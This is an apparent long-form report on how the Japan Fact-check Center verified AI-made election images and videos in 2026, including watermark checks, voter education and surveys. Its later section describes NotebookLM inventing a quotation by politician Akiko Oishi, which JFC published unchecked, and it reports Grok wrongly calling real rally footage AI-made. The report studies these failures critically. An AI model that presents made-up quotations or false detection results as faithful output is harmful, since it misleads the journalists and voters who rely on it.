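A watermark is better evidence than any of these guesses because the AI tool's maker put it there on purpose. Some watermarks are visible, such as the mark on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and the Grok logo that was still on the Temu picture. But people who pay for an AI tool can often generate pictures without a visible mark, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*.

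Chatbots seem to rely heavily on the visible mark. In January 2026, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's newsletter on information warfare reported a test of whether chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could recognise Sora videos. The chatbots failed at a considerable rate once the testers had removed the mark. Even ChatGPT was unreliable, although OpenAI makes both it and Sora. This makes chatbots little help to voters, who can read the mark themselves and most need help when someone has removed it.

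SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google developed. SlashGear's *Worried An Image Was Made By AI?* describes it as digital markers in an image's pixels. In simple terms, the software makes tiny changes to the colours of many pixels as it generates a picture. Together, these changes form a pattern that a detector designed for it can search for. SynthID also has versions for video, sound and text.

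Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive when a social media company strips out the metadata. Content Credentials, a rival system that Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony support, record how someone made or edited an image, which is more informative than a simple mark. But that record is normally part of the file's metadata, so it is easily lost.

Google began testing a public SynthID detector in June 2025. It then covered content from Google's own tools and from partners such as Nvidia, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Can you tell if an image is AI-made?*. Google's generators include Gemini, Imagen for images, Veo for video and Lyria for music. In May 2026 OpenAI announced it would put SynthID in every image made with ChatGPT, with its programming tool Codex or through its interface for other companies' software. OpenAI also offers a page where anyone can check an uploaded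 image for the watermark, JFC reports.

OpenAI's decision came three months after the lower house election. In February, a checker could not count on finding a SynthID mark in a picture from ChatGPT, so the method would have been less useful to JFC during the campaign than its more recent successes suggest. In one of those later cases, JFC found OpenAI's watermark in a picture styled as a television news programme, with captions declaring that New Year visits to shrines were discriminatory. The post that spread the picture described a Muslim invasion of Japan.

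A detected SynthID mark is strong evidence that AI was used, because cameras don't produce the pattern and it is very unlikely to occur by chance. A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real. The picture may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, an older version of a tool, or free software that its user has modified. Heavy editing may also have damaged the pattern.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a checker thinks a picture is as likely to be AI-made as real, half of all AI-made pictures carry a readable mark, and the detector wrongly finds a mark in one of every 1,000 real pictures. If the detector finds a mark, the probability that AI made the picture rises from 50 percent to 99.8 percent. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 33 percent. In an election the second figure should be higher, since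 people who intend to deceive can choose tools that leave no mark.

The choice of tool also matters. Google's Gemini app can look for SynthID, but for content from other companies' AI it offers only general observations about odd lighting, repeated patterns and errors in small details, according to Deccan Herald's *Deepfake Alert* (2025). Users may mistake these educated guesses for a watermark reading. Google's reverse image search can also reveal the watermark. In its guide, Full Fact describes a picture of masked men with axes in a hospital, supposedly in Birmingham, which Google's search labelled "Made with Google AI".

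Even a definite watermark result does not show what in an image is false. A person can use an AI tool to brighten a real photograph, and the new version may carry the same watermark as a fully invented image. In the Pochin case, the watermark showed that someone had used Google's AI on the picture, but Full Fact needed the original to show that the editor had replaced the supporters.

### Asking the people shown

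JFC also asks the people and organisations involved and looks at their official sites. Sometimes this is enough to show that a post is false, without proving that its image is AI-made. Before Japan played Brazil at the 2026 World Cup, a post in Portuguese infuriated Brazilian fans by quoting a supposed Japanese player, Ren Aoki, who was already celebrating his team's place in the last 16. JFC found that Japan's squad had no player of that name, so the quote could not be real. It also concluded that the photograph of him was probably AI-made.

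Politicians' denials are weaker evidence, because a politician who really had said something disgraceful would have every reason to deny it. A denial is more convincing if it can be checked against something the politician doesn't control. In December 2025 a video on Facebook credited Kimi Onoda, the economic security minister, with freezing 64,000 Chinese bank accounts, and cited the Asahi Shimbun. She called the story a complete hoax and said that such matters were outside her responsibilities. JFC also looked for the supposed news reports and found none.

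Official sites have a similar limit. They can show that a candidate has adopted a slogan, but a candidate may have used a slogan that doesn't appear there.

### Reaching a verdict

JFC chooses among five verdicts based on how much of a claim is wrong and how important that part is. "Almost accurate" allows for some errors if the important parts are right. "Inaccurate" covers claims that are partly right but have errors or gaps in important parts, and claims that mislead. "False" covers claims that contain serious errors or leave out most of something essential.

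Two rumours about the mall explosion in Kumamoto show how JFC distinguishes "false" from "baseless" claims. One was that a gas-powered generating system caused the explosion. JFC called this false because the economy ministry had confirmed that the mall had no such system. The other was that terrorists were responsible. JFC called this baseless because nobody had yet established the cause, although the ministry had mentioned a possible gas leak from another source.

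People also use real pictures to support claims that JFC judges inaccurate. In November 2025, people shared a picture of the potato-heavy meals that people in Japan would supposedly eat if China stopped exporting food. JFC traced the picture to a 2022 Asahi Shimbun article, where it showed what people would eat if Japan imported no food from anywhere.

The rating scale works better for statements than for images or videos. A video of giant hail isn't partly right the way a statistic can be, and a fake with no caption may make no definite claim. In such cases JFC tends to say plainly what it found, for instance that the video does not show a real event. This tells readers more than a label would, but it makes the results harder to count.

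JFC publishes the article on its site and on social media. If it later changes a verdict, it publishes what it calls a correction. If a detail was wrong but the verdict is unchanged, it publishes an amendment, as it did in May 2026 after reporting seven cases of hantavirus instead of eight. In both cases, a note at the end of the article identifies the change.

### A fake poster in Okinawa

The center's check of the Genta Koja poster involved most of these steps, although the poster comes from the campaign for governor of Okinawa in August 2026, half a year after the lower house election. Koja, a former deputy mayor of Naha, the prefecture's capital, had the support of the LDP, the Japan Innovation Party and several other parties. On 21 August someone posted the image, with its slogan about the national interest, on X.

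The image that seemed to be the original had disappeared by the time JFC wrote about it, but several other accounts had posted similar ones. JFC linked to archived copies of the posts so that readers could still see them if they were deleted. Unusually, it gave no figures for reposts or views. It justified the check on the grounds that the election was near.

The checker, Shunsaku Kiyama, looked at Koja's official site on 24 August and did not find the slogan. He also found that Yoshitoyo Arakaki had replied to the 21 August post. Arakaki, an LDP member of the prefectural assembly who described himself as part of Koja's campaign, wrote that the campaign had never used such a phrase. He added that he was grateful for the support but that people would take the words in different ways, and he asked the user to act accordingly. The 21 August post later became unavailable.

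Kiyama then uploaded the image to OpenAI's page, which detected a SynthID watermark from OpenAI. Koja's campaign told JFC that it had not made the image or put out any such message. On 26 August, the day before the official campaign began, JFC published its conclusion that the poster was made with generative AI and not by the campaign.

The watermark is close to proof that someone made the image with OpenAI's software, but it cannot show who. The evidence that Koja's team did not make the poster is weaker, consisting of the team's own denial, Arakaki's reply and the official site. Arakaki's reply is probably the best of these, because he wrote it publicly before JFC's article appeared and was asking an apparent supporter to stop, which would be odd if the campaign had secretly made the poster. JFC did not identify the maker.

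The check came five days after the post that Arakaki answered. This was quick enough for Okinawa, where the official campaign had not yet started, but a similar delay would have taken up almost half of the lower house campaign in February. The poster was also only one of the items in circulation. On the day of the September vote, JFC noted that AI deepfakes, abuse and one-sided videos had been spreading, and that the local newspaper Ryukyu Shimpo was checking claims about the race.

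### Real footage that people took for a fake

The video of the crowd at a Chudo street speech, which some people called AI-generated during the February election, was real. Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026) describes this claim and the four others in a Toyo University survey by Professor Morihiro Ogasawara as confirmed false information. Of the 1,793 respondents, 11.8 percent had come across the claim, and 67 percent of those, or about 8 percent of all respondents, believed it.

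*ボーターズ* prints these results without naming who confirmed that the footage was real, so its readers cannot check the evidence as they could in an ordinary JFC article. The Decoder describes a case in which Grok told users that a candidate's real rally footage was AI-generated. This may be the same video, but The Decoder names neither the candidate nor the party.

Most of the usual steps are little help when a genuine video of a candidate's crowd is suspected of being AI-generated. A reverse image search finds no earlier original, because the clip is the original. The lack of a watermark doesn't prove that the clip is real. Compression may have produced faults that look like signs of AI, and a detector may have flagged the clip by mistake. The candidate's insistence that the crowd was there doesn't settle the question, because the candidate would say the same if the clip were fake.

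Checkers therefore need positive evidence that the event took place. The best evidence is footage from other cameras, preferably from people with no connection to the campaign. If a television crew and two passers-by filmed the same speech from different sides, a checker can compare the banners, the coats in the front row and the moment when the crowd applauded. Faking four clips that agree on such details is much harder than faking one. Reporters and police officers who were at the speech can also describe the size of the crowd. A rival party's supporters would be especially good witnesses because they have no reason to exaggerate it.

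The center can also check the place and time. Shop signs and the shape of a junction should match a map or older photographs of the street, and the shadows should fit the hour. Weather was unusually useful in this election because heavy snow fell in many areas, so bare ground in a video supposedly from a snowbound town would suggest it was filmed on a different day. The candidate's campaign can also provide the full recording from the phone, with its metadata intact.

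All of this shows that there was a crowd, but not that it was as large as it looks, since a low camera angle or tight framing can make 200 people look like 2,000. A checker has to assess the crowd's size separately from the claim about AI.

The claim that a photograph of Takaichi's crowd came from the Shibuya countdown is easier to test than the claim that it was made with AI, because a checker can find pictures of the countdown and compare them with it. An accusation of AI is easier to make, since the accuser doesn't have to point to an earlier picture, but that leaves the checker with nothing to compare.

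This convenience creates the liar's dividend. A politician secretly recorded taking a bribe can claim that AI made the recording. The excuse is easy to make and doesn't have to convince everyone, because a few days of doubt may be enough if the vote is near. Someone could even run an authentic photograph through an AI tool to add a watermark, then cite the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

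It is not clear that anybody lied in the Chudo case. Some of those who doubted the crowd was real may have sincerely believed they had spotted a fake. But honest mistakes like this make it easier for others to lie about real footage. Unreliable detectors make the problem worse, because anyone who wants to dismiss a real video can quote a wrong result.

Fact-checkers may add to the suspicion, since each article about a fake reminds readers that fakes exist. Furuta wrote in a JFC newsletter in November 2025 that incidents involving AI fakes undermine trust in all information, and that thinking critically is different from believing nothing. The news agency Kyodo and the Asahi Shimbun had just withdrawn a photograph of a raccoon dog with a sea turtle in its mouth because someone had altered it with AI. The town of Onagawa had warned its residents about a bear because of an AI-made picture. Outsiders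 had supplied the images in both cases.

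## What the center told voters to do

In the November 2025 newsletter about the raccoon dog and the bear, Furuta also pointed readers to JFC's free online course on verifying images and videos and thinking critically. Takaichi called the election two months later, with so little notice that voters had to rely largely on existing lessons. According to the OECD entry, which does not name the fact-checkers, those who warned about the fabricated street interviews during the campaign also urged people to verify sources.

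JFC sets out its method in a short booklet on three basic checks and four search techniques. The booklet is probably older than the campaign, since its latest example is from October 2024. It begins with a survey from JFC's work with GLOCOM, in which people shown false claims judged them correct 51.5 percent of the time, judged them wrong 14.5 percent of the time, and answered "don't know" the remaining 34 percent. JFC blames the mistakes on bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits one's views and rejecting whatever doesn't, and warns readers not to assume that only other people are fooled.

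### Source, evidence and other reports

JFC tells readers to check the source first. They should ask whether the person who posted the material was at the scene or in a position to know, when they posted it, and whether anyone has fabricated or altered it. The account's earlier posts are often enough to judge this. After the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, some accounts that had until just before then been posting from abroad in other languages posted calls for rescue in Japanese. They had copied real Japanese users' posts to attract attention and earn money. JFC also tells readers to look closely at the account's ID and the website's address, because anyone can use a famous person's name.

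JFC next tells voters to check the evidence. A post quoting a politician doesn't show that the politician said it, and JFC regularly finds quotations that are invented or taken out of context. Even a genuine document may not support the claim. JFC's example is a post citing the health ministry's figures on deaths after Covid-19 vaccination. The reader has to check whether the figures come from the ministry and, separately, whether the vaccine caused the deaths.

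The last basic check is to look for other reports. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of black smoke near the Pentagon spread with false reports of a large explosion there. JFC reasons that CNN and the New York Times would have reported a real explosion at once, so a reader who looked for their coverage would not have been fooled. But JFC acknowledges that some American and Japanese media did report the explosion, and a reader who stopped at the first news story might have believed it. The booklet therefore recommends comparing several sources, including public bodies and experts. People directly involved are worth reading too, though they may tell the story in their own favour.

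Looking for other reports of an event works best when the event is large. No newsroom would miss an explosion at the Pentagon, but many real remarks at street-corner speeches never make the news, so a voter who found no report about a suspicious clip learned little about whether it was real. The February campaign made this problem worse. Ogasawara, who ran the Toyo University survey of voters, told Jiji Press that there was apparently more false information than television and other news media could handle.

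### Four ways to search

The four techniques are advanced search, image search, video search and the use of open data. Advanced search mostly means typing more precise words. Someone checking the cost of a Covid-19 vaccination should enter the name of the vaccine, the programme and the word for the patient's share of the cost, not just "vaccine". JFC also lists five operators, short commands that narrow a search. The election uses in the table are illustrations.

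| Operator | Limits results to | Possible use in an election |
|---|---|---|
| site: | one website or domain | Seeing whether a pledge appears on a party's own site |
| after: | pages published from a given date | Finding reports since the campaign opened |
| before: | pages published up to a given date | Finding out whether a "new" scandal is an old story |
| filetype: | one file format | Finding a manifesto in PDF |
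| inurl: | pages with certain text in their address | Finding a candidate's profile page |

JFC advises people to keep trying different searches. If they still find nothing, the information may not be online, or they may have searched badly.

JFC recommends checking pictures with Google Lens, which its own staff use. The user clicks the camera icon at the right of the search box in Chrome, selects part of the picture and compares it with the results. JFC adds that if nothing similar turns up, somebody may have fabricated the picture. This advice is a little risky for voters, because someone who applied it too strictly would have doubted the real Chudo crowd.

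Video search begins the same way, with a still from the clip. The search often turns up a longer recording that someone cut to a few dozen seconds, or a foreign video whose Japanese subtitles don't match what the speaker says. When Google Lens fails, JFC suggests searching YouTube for the people shown, the event or the venue.

Open data means public records and databases. The booklet recommends two Japanese government sites (e-Gov for administrative data and e-Stat for statistics) and Google's Fact Check Explorer, which searches fact-checks from around the world. JFC lists Fact Check Explorer last, but a busy voter would probably do better to start there, since someone may have already checked the claim.

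### Trying it on a street interview

Suppose a 20-second clip shows a woman of about 80 telling a reporter that everybody on her street is voting for Takaichi. A voter could apply JFC's advice as follows.

1. Open the account that posted the clip and read its ID and earlier posts. A long run of different pensioners with the same opinion is a bad sign.
2. If the microphone has a broadcaster's logo on it, look for the interview on the broadcaster's own site.
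3. Search for a still with Google Lens, then search YouTube for the programme and the place. A longer version would show what came before and after.
4. Look for the clip in Fact Check Explorer.
5. Consider what the clip would prove if it were real. One woman's opinion of her neighbours is poor evidence of how they will vote, let alone how the country will.

Checking the account and the broadcaster would have been enough for a similar set of fakes in Australia. *Aussie street interviews are AI fakes* (Lee, 2026) describes a Facebook page called Aussie Updates, whose invented interviews carried branding like that of 7NEWS, SBS News and ABC News Radio. Facebook's information about the page showed that its operators were in Sri Lanka. A foreign operator is a good reason not to trust a page that poses as local news, though it doesn't prove that a clip is AI-made.

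A Japanese prankster working from Osaka would leave no such clue, and might invent a small local channel instead of copying a famous one. Steps one to four could then all fail, but the fifth would still work because it doesn't require the voter to decide whether the woman exists. Flattering fakes also give a false picture of other voters, and the fifth step guards against that too.

### Warning people in advance

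Most of this advice is for people who have already seen a suspicious clip. JFC describes prebunking, by contrast, as a preventive measure that teaches people the methods behind false information, so that similar material is less likely to fool them later.

Prebunking comes from inoculation theory in psychology, which compares resistance to misinformation with immunity from a vaccine. According to Kenneth, people who see a small, harmless example of a misleading message, with an explanation of why it misleads, should find it easier to recognise the same trick in a new message. A prebunking lesson on the street interviews might show one invented pensioner and point out that nobody can look up an unnamed passer-by. Viewers can then apply that lesson to interviews with other unnamed people, such as a student or taxi driver.

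Warning voters in advance would suit a Japanese campaign. A fact-check deals with one claim after it has spread, and nearly half of those who voted in February did so before election day. A warning issued before the campaign can reach early voters. It has to anticipate the type of trick, though not the exact claim. A lesson on clips that attack candidates might not have prepared anyone for fake clips of pensioners who adored the prime minister.

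EFCSN's *Adding to the Fact-Checking Toolkit* (2025), from a network of European fact-checking organisations, says research has shown that both prebunking and debunking are effective, and recommends using them together. Many of the network's members regularly publish prebunking material, but others do not, and the paper mentions the demands of a busy newsroom. Fact-checkers have an interest in finding that these methods work. "Effective" can also mean several things, since people may recognise a trick in a quiz minutes after a lesson but miss it a month later while scrolling on their phones.

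Voters who are warned about fakes may also become suspicious of everything. A lesson that makes people reject more fakes is not a success if they reject real videos just as often. To be useful for elections, an experiment should therefore show people both real and fake clips, randomly decide who gets the warning, and test them again after a few weeks. The warning works if it widens the margin by which people trust real clips over fakes. A general fall in trust would be a failure, and in February it would have helped anyone who wanted to dismiss the Chudo crowd.

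### Courses and a workshop

Besides the free course, JFC offers a certification test and trains instructors, according to its Japanese activity report. The instructor training is a 90-minute online session held once a month. Those who finish receive a badge and materials for use in classrooms or workplaces, according to JFC's advertisement for the session of 27 September 2026. This suits an organisation with two full-time staff, since one session can lead to dozens of lessons that JFC doesn't have to give. However, 90 minutes is short for someone who will have to answer a sceptical class's questions about political bias.

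In late 2025, JFC helped run the Youth Fact-check Championship, a contest for younger people, with the student start-up Classroom Adventure and fact-checkers from Taiwan, Thailand, India and Mongolia. Teams competed at verifying information, and the best Japanese teams went on to face teams from other countries.

LY Corporation, one of JFC's funders, organised a workshop in Tokyo shortly before a general election for about 20 junior high and high school students, most of them probably too young to vote. Japan Today's *Social media-savvy teens given chance to spot fake news in Japan election* does not mention JFC taking part. The students learned about fake accounts and worked in groups on real examples, including an AI-made image, a composite of several photographs and misleading edits, discussing how to decide whether information was reliable. Much like JFC's booklet, the workshop stressed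 where information comes from and the use of primary sources. In a survey by LY, 88 percent of respondents thought too little was being done to inform people about false information.

In a high-school lesson in *ボーターズ*, the teacher shows students the five false claims from the Toyo University survey without saying that they are false. Students raise their hands if they have come across a claim, and again if they thought it was true. The teacher then shows them the survey results, and they discuss why people spread such stories. The lesson aims to keep students from passing false stories on. This is a more modest goal than spotting every fake and probably a more realistic one, because students can decide not to forward something even when they can't tell whether it is real.

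### When looking closely is not enough

In a June 2026 essay, Furuta concluded that people can no longer recognise AI fakes by eye, which raises the question of how useful this teaching is. He writes that fakes also circulated during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, but that the videos of 2026 are of a different order. Yet he also recommends a JFC guide whose title means "How to recognise deepfakes" as an example of practical teaching based on JFC's checks.

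He has contradicted himself only if recognising a fake means staring at the face rather than investigating the clip, and JFC's other advice is mostly about investigating. The advice to look for a blurred outline or an odd mouth is outdated. It was never a complete test, and it can now do harm, because a voter who has learned it may examine a good fake, find a normal mouth and conclude that the video is real. Full Fact had already warned in April 2025 that AI images were becoming harder to identify.

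JFC still looks for visual faults itself. In August 2026 it checked a nine-second video of fireworks in the shape of Chiikawa, a popular cartoon character, which had more than 2.25 million views. From about the third second, the sparks that form the character's outline hang motionless while new fireworks go up beneath them. The people and boats at the bottom never move, which often happens when someone uses AI to turn a still image into a video. JFC also ran the clip through Hive's detector, which rated it as probably AI-made. It warned that the person who posted the video was directing people to an outside link in the replies.

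People can still spot careless fakes like this by eye, as with the giant hail in May. The checks on source, evidence and other reports are more reliable because they don't depend on how good the picture is. Making a fake pensioner more realistic doesn't improve the account's history or put the interview on a broadcaster's website. Dates are especially useful. After a debris flow struck the border between Nepal and China on 26 August 2026, people shared a video of an elephant supposedly rescuing someone from the flood. JFC found that the same video had been online before the flood, so the claim was false whether or not the video was AI-made. JFC's newsletter of 6 September similarly said it was unclear whether some of the videos then circulating were deepfakes, but they were at least older than the events they supposedly showed. Searching for the original is less dependable, since a wholly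 generated clip has none.

The bigger problem may be time. A street interview lasts 20 seconds, and even a quick version of the five steps takes several minutes. JFC concedes in the booklet that people are busy and can't check everything they see. Somebody who watches 50 short videos on the train will check perhaps one of them, if any. It would make sense for voters to check only clips that they are about to forward or that might change their vote, and to treat the rest as entertainment, although impressions from unchecked clips can still add up.

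The distinction Furuta drew in November between critical thinking and believing nothing addresses the fear that such lessons breed cynicism. The booklet likewise defines critical thinking as examining information instead of instantly accepting or rejecting it. By that definition, dismissing every awkward video as AI is as uncritical as believing them all.

### Who wants to check

During the first week of the campaign, JFC and the research and technology company Dentsu Soken surveyed 5,000 people aged 15 to 69 online for their Information Integrity Survey 2026. The survey ran from 30 January to 1 February, used quotas to match the population by sex and age, and was supervised by Shinichi Yamaguchi of GLOCOM. Dentsu Soken (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, which online panels rarely provide. The survey also left out everyone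 aged 70 or over. This omission is important because turnout in the February election was about 71 percent among people aged 70 to 74, compared with 35 percent among those aged 20 to 24, according to sample figures in *ボーターズ*.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understood the term "fake news" | 66.2% |
| Understood "misinformation/disinformation" | 50.1% |
| Understood "echo chamber" | 8.6% |
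| Understood "filter bubble" | 6.8% |
| Thought users should learn to recognise correct information in the face of malicious AI-made falsehoods | 68.6% |
| Thought schools should teach people to use information properly | 62.3% |
| Did not particularly want to verify information and news | 31.9% |

A filter bubble forms when recommendation software keeps showing people the kind of material they already like, and an echo chamber forms when people hear mainly from those who agree with them. Many people know that YouTube will offer them another Takaichi video after the first, even if they don't know the researchers' term for this, so the low figures for these terms are less alarming than they look.

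The last figure in the table is more worrying for JFC, whose advice assumes that voters want to check. The answer is ambiguous because the question was about which organisations should verify information. Some respondents may have meant that they didn't want to do it themselves, and others that nobody needed to do it. It was still the most popular answer, ahead of public institutions at 28.4 percent.

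Dentsu Soken concludes that people know they should learn to judge information but do not do so. That seems likely, but the main findings cover what respondents know and think. They don't include how often respondents had looked up a source or searched for an image in the past week, which would better show whether the lessons are working.

### The list for local elections

On 4 September 2026, during the campaign for governor of Okinawa, JFC published a prebunking article by Ayako Nezu on false claims typical of local elections. Nezu describes four patterns and illustrates them with earlier fact-checks.

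The first is a fake image or video of a candidate, such as the Koja poster. A fake picture from the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo showed Yuriko Koike speaking behind a banner that called her the top graduate of Cairo University. The banner was plain white in Nippon TV's original footage. Other posts invent a candidate's record or promises. Posts in Okinawa blamed Denny Tamaki for the decision to move an American base to Henoko, but he was not in parliament when the cabinet approved the move in 1999, and he later opposed it.

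Another pattern is selective editing. In 2025 people claimed that the governor of Miyagi, Yoshihiro Murai, approved of burial without cremation. He had mentioned temporary burials after the 2011 earthquake, but right afterwards he said he had completely abandoned the idea of introducing the practice. The last pattern is claims of fraud, which often arise when broadcasters name a winner before officials have counted any votes. Broadcasters predict the result from data such as surveys of early voters.

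Nezu's advice is more specific to elections than the booklet's. She tells readers to consult official campaign sites, election commissions and news reports, to watch the full programme a clip comes from, and to look for a picture's original or a watermark such as SynthID. When a post attributes a story to a newspaper, she advises looking for it on that newspaper's site.

The article appeared more than a week after the official campaign began, when some of the claims it warned about were already circulating. For voters who had seen those claims, it was partly a fact-check. It should be more useful as an advance warning before the nationwide local elections of 2027, when many of the same claims are likely to return with different names.

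## The center's own error with AI

JFC's booklet warns readers that a post quoting a politician doesn't show that the politician said it. On 5 February 2026, three days before the vote, JFC itself published an article on the party leaders' debates that attributed a false quotation to Akiko Oishi, then of the left-wing opposition party Reiwa Shinsengumi. The quotation appears nowhere in the debate video. Generative AI had supplied it, and nobody had checked it against the recording.

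The false quotation stayed online until late June, when JFC deleted it and apologised after a complaint from outside. On 25 November the steering committee released an incident report and a prevention plan, announced in JFC's *2026年衆院選 党首討論記事の訂正に関する報告書と再発防止計画の公表について* (2026). *日本ファクトチェックセンター、衆院選の党首討論記事で実在しない発言を掲載 AIの抽出を動画で確認せず* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞, summarises both documents and gives most of the detail that follows.

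### How the statement got in

Furuta wrote the article himself. On 27 January, the day the official campaign began, he loaded transcripts of six debates into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user supplies. He told it to pick out statements that someone could verify objectively and scientifically. It returned 15, none by Oishi.

Over the next several days the newsroom checked all 15 against the videos. It chose two of Takaichi's statements for verdicts, one about defence spending and one about local finance departments. It decided to explain the context of two other statements without rating them, a remark by Takaichi about consumption tax and a forecast by Fumitake Fujita of the Japan Innovation Party that medical costs would reach 80 trillion yen in 15 years.

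All four statements came from the governing parties. The newsroom worried that it would seem to be checking only those parties, so it ran another extraction, and this time the list included Oishi's statement. That statement went into the draft although nobody had looked for it in the video or entered it in the newsroom's tracking sheet. On 5 February Furuta decided to publish after a brief check. The article had no clearly assigned editor.

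JFC's worry about balance was reasonable, since people often accuse it of bias. But a newsroom that needs an opposition statement has a motive to welcome whatever the software finds. Oishi's statement met that need, so it was not chosen on its merits alone, as the 15 statements from January were.

### Why a model can invent a quotation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the likely next word, or piece of a word, from the text it has received and what it has written so far. When it extracts a quotation from a transcript, it usually generates the words in the same way instead of copying them directly. The transcript makes the speaker's real words very likely, so most extracts are right, but the process doesn't guarantee it.

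The model has also learned from other text how politicians of different parties tend to talk. If a user asks for a checkable claim by an opposition leader and the transcript contains no good example, the model may produce a typical claim instead of answering that there is none. It may also merge two remarks or attribute one speaker's words to another. 日本時事新聞 explains why nobody caught the Oishi statement, but not which of these errors produced it.

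Researchers call such output a hallucination. Slides from JAI-Trust (2026), a Japanese project that builds safety tests for generative AI, define the term as output that departs from the facts, the input, the supporting documents, the instructions or logic. The slides separate factual accuracy from faithfulness to the source. The statement attributed to Oishi failed on faithfulness because she had not said it, whether or not its figures were correct.

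*New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, attributes hallucinations to probabilistic systems that neither understand accuracy nor intend to deceive. One of its examples is Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A reader could have traced the bee story to the original joke, but would have found no source for the Oishi statement.

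A language model can still hallucinate when it is given the right documents, though they help. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues collected more than 17,000 real claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and gave a model web search results as evidence about them. The evidence made the model's verdicts significantly more accurate, but the model still hallucinated when it explained its reasons. It was built on Llama 3, an old model by now, and newer models probably hallucinate less. JFC's case shows that a tool designed to work from the user's own documents could still hallucinate in 2026.

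An invented quotation is also hard to spot by reading, because the model produces something the speaker could plausibly have said. An editor who knew Oishi's politics well might have been more easily fooled than one who didn't. The only good test was to check the quotation against the debate itself.

The statement needed that test when it moved from the AI's list into the draft. Furuta could have searched the transcripts for two or three distinctive words, then played the video where those words appeared. Failing to find them would have been reason enough to leave the statement out, so he would not have needed to watch six debates to prove that Oishi never said it.

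JFC does this routinely with other people's posts. In November 2026, a post with more than 8.2 million views claimed that Takaichi was abolishing pensions and included a video of her that ran for three minutes and 17 seconds. JFC checked the original video and found that she never used the word "pension".

### The reader's five demands

The complaint reached JFC on 21 June, 136 days after publication. It came from a reader, whom 日本時事新聞 does not name, and contained five demands.

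| Statement | What the reader wanted | What JFC did |
|---|---|---|
| Oishi's supposed statement | Retraction and an apology | Deleted it, published a correction and apologised |
| Takaichi on defence spending | Withdrawal of the verdict "misleading" and an apology | Kept the verdict, reworded it as "misleading and inaccurate" and added a link to the 2026 US National Defense Strategy |
| Takaichi on local finance departments | Withdrawal of "misleading" | Reworded it as "misleading and inaccurate" |
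| Fujita on medical costs | A change to "almost accurate" and an apology | Removed the words "basis unclear" and added a link to a government document |
| Takaichi on consumption tax | A change to "almost accurate" | Nothing |

Four of the five demands asked for kinder treatment of governing-party politicians. JFC fully met only the demand about Oishi. 日本時事新聞 reports no reaction from Oishi or her party, although JFC had misquoted her.

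The new wording of the Takaichi verdicts was probably not what the reader wanted, since "misleading and inaccurate" sounds harsher than "misleading". JFC made the change for consistency. Its scale counts misleading claims as "inaccurate", and earlier articles had used the full phrase, which Furuta's article had shortened to save space. On 25 November, the day it restored the full phrase, JFC also applied it to a Threads post quoting Takaichi as saying she did not guarantee peace from tomorrow. She had used those words, but the post left out the beginning of the sentence, which referred to the peace of the past.

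The Fujita item is more troubling than the wording, and AI had nothing to do with it. Before he began reporting, Furuta knew of a projection by the health ministry and other government bodies that medical benefits would cost 80.2 trillion yen in fiscal 2040, which is very close to what Fujita said. An expert then told the newsroom that there are various ways to look at medical cost data, and the article called the basis of Fujita's figure unclear without showing the projection.

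Benefits are not the same as total medical spending, and that difference needed explaining, but readers who saw the projection could have judged it for themselves. Without the projection, they would have thought that Fujita had no official source. The prevention plan calls the omission inappropriate. The phrase "basis unclear" was also easily confused with the formal verdict "baseless", although the passage was not supposed to contain a verdict. JFC removed the phrase on 29 July.

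Omitting the projection was in one respect a worse lapse than the invented quotation, because Furuta knew that the projection existed but did not know that the Oishi statement was false. No rule about AI would have prevented the omission, but an editor might have by asking what the government's own forecast was.

### What the committee did

The June correction addressed the quotation and included initial measures on AI and double-checking. According to its announcement, the steering committee then widened the inquiry, telling the newsroom to re-examine everything the reader had raised and having the secretariat conduct interviews. The inquiry revealed the problems with the government projection, the verdicts, the records, and the editing and publication of the article. The committee then asked for the incident report and the prevention plan, and reviewed both before releasing them.

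The records were poor even for the parts of the work that went well. The newsroom had not properly noted who checked the AI's extracts, when or how, and it had kept no shared record of the extraction that produced the Oishi statement. Interview notes and documents were kept in different places, so colleagues could not retrace what Furuta had done. In July and August the reader sent 36 more questions, which the secretariat answered after the committee had checked its replies.

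The newsroom identified two other causes. It had never decided who should edit articles written by the editor-in-chief. This article also did not go through the usual steps for a fact-check, because it mixed fact-checking with explanation.

### Nine measures

Most of the measures in the prevention plan correspond to a particular failure in February. The last two are more general.

| Measure | Failure it addresses |
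|---|---|
| 1. The author and an editor each check statements, quotations and figures against the video, audio or original text, without relying on AI output or transcripts | Nobody compared the Oishi statement with the video |
| 2. Every article except routine notices has at least two editors besides the author, or JFC does not publish it | The article had no clear editor |
| 3. At least two editors check the evidence, context, reasoning and verdict, and approve publication | Furuta published on his own judgment, and the article left out the projection that supported Fujita |
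| 4. Staff treat AI output as unverified, tell readers when AI did central work such as finding statements, and record the tool, prompt and time | An AI extract went into the draft unchecked and unrecorded |
| 5. Staff record who checked which source | Colleagues could not retrace the work |
| 6. Each article belongs to one of six categories, and only fact-checks carry verdicts | The mixed format bypassed the usual steps |
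| 7. Fact-checks carry a label in the headline and the verdict in the thumbnail, and other headlines avoid words that suggest a verdict | Readers could confuse comments with formal verdicts |
| 8. The newsroom reviews its output and corrections monthly, and its whole process at least once a year and after any serious correction | Gaps in the process went unnoticed until a reader complained |
| 9. After a serious correction, JFC publishes a report and a plan, and reports on progress three months later | A full public account took until November |

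The first measure matters most, because the Oishi statement was plausible and two editors who only read the draft would probably have passed it. They would have caught the error by opening the video. The measure also covers transcript errors, which can lead to a politician being misquoted even when no chatbot is used.

Part of the fourth measure is a stricter version of a rule in JFC's August 2024 guidelines, which barred staff from using AI-written text in articles unless a person had confirmed it. The newsroom admitted breaking that rule, so a stricter version may not work better by itself. The required records and approvals are more promising because they let colleagues notice a missing entry, and in February nobody had a way to see that a check had been missed.

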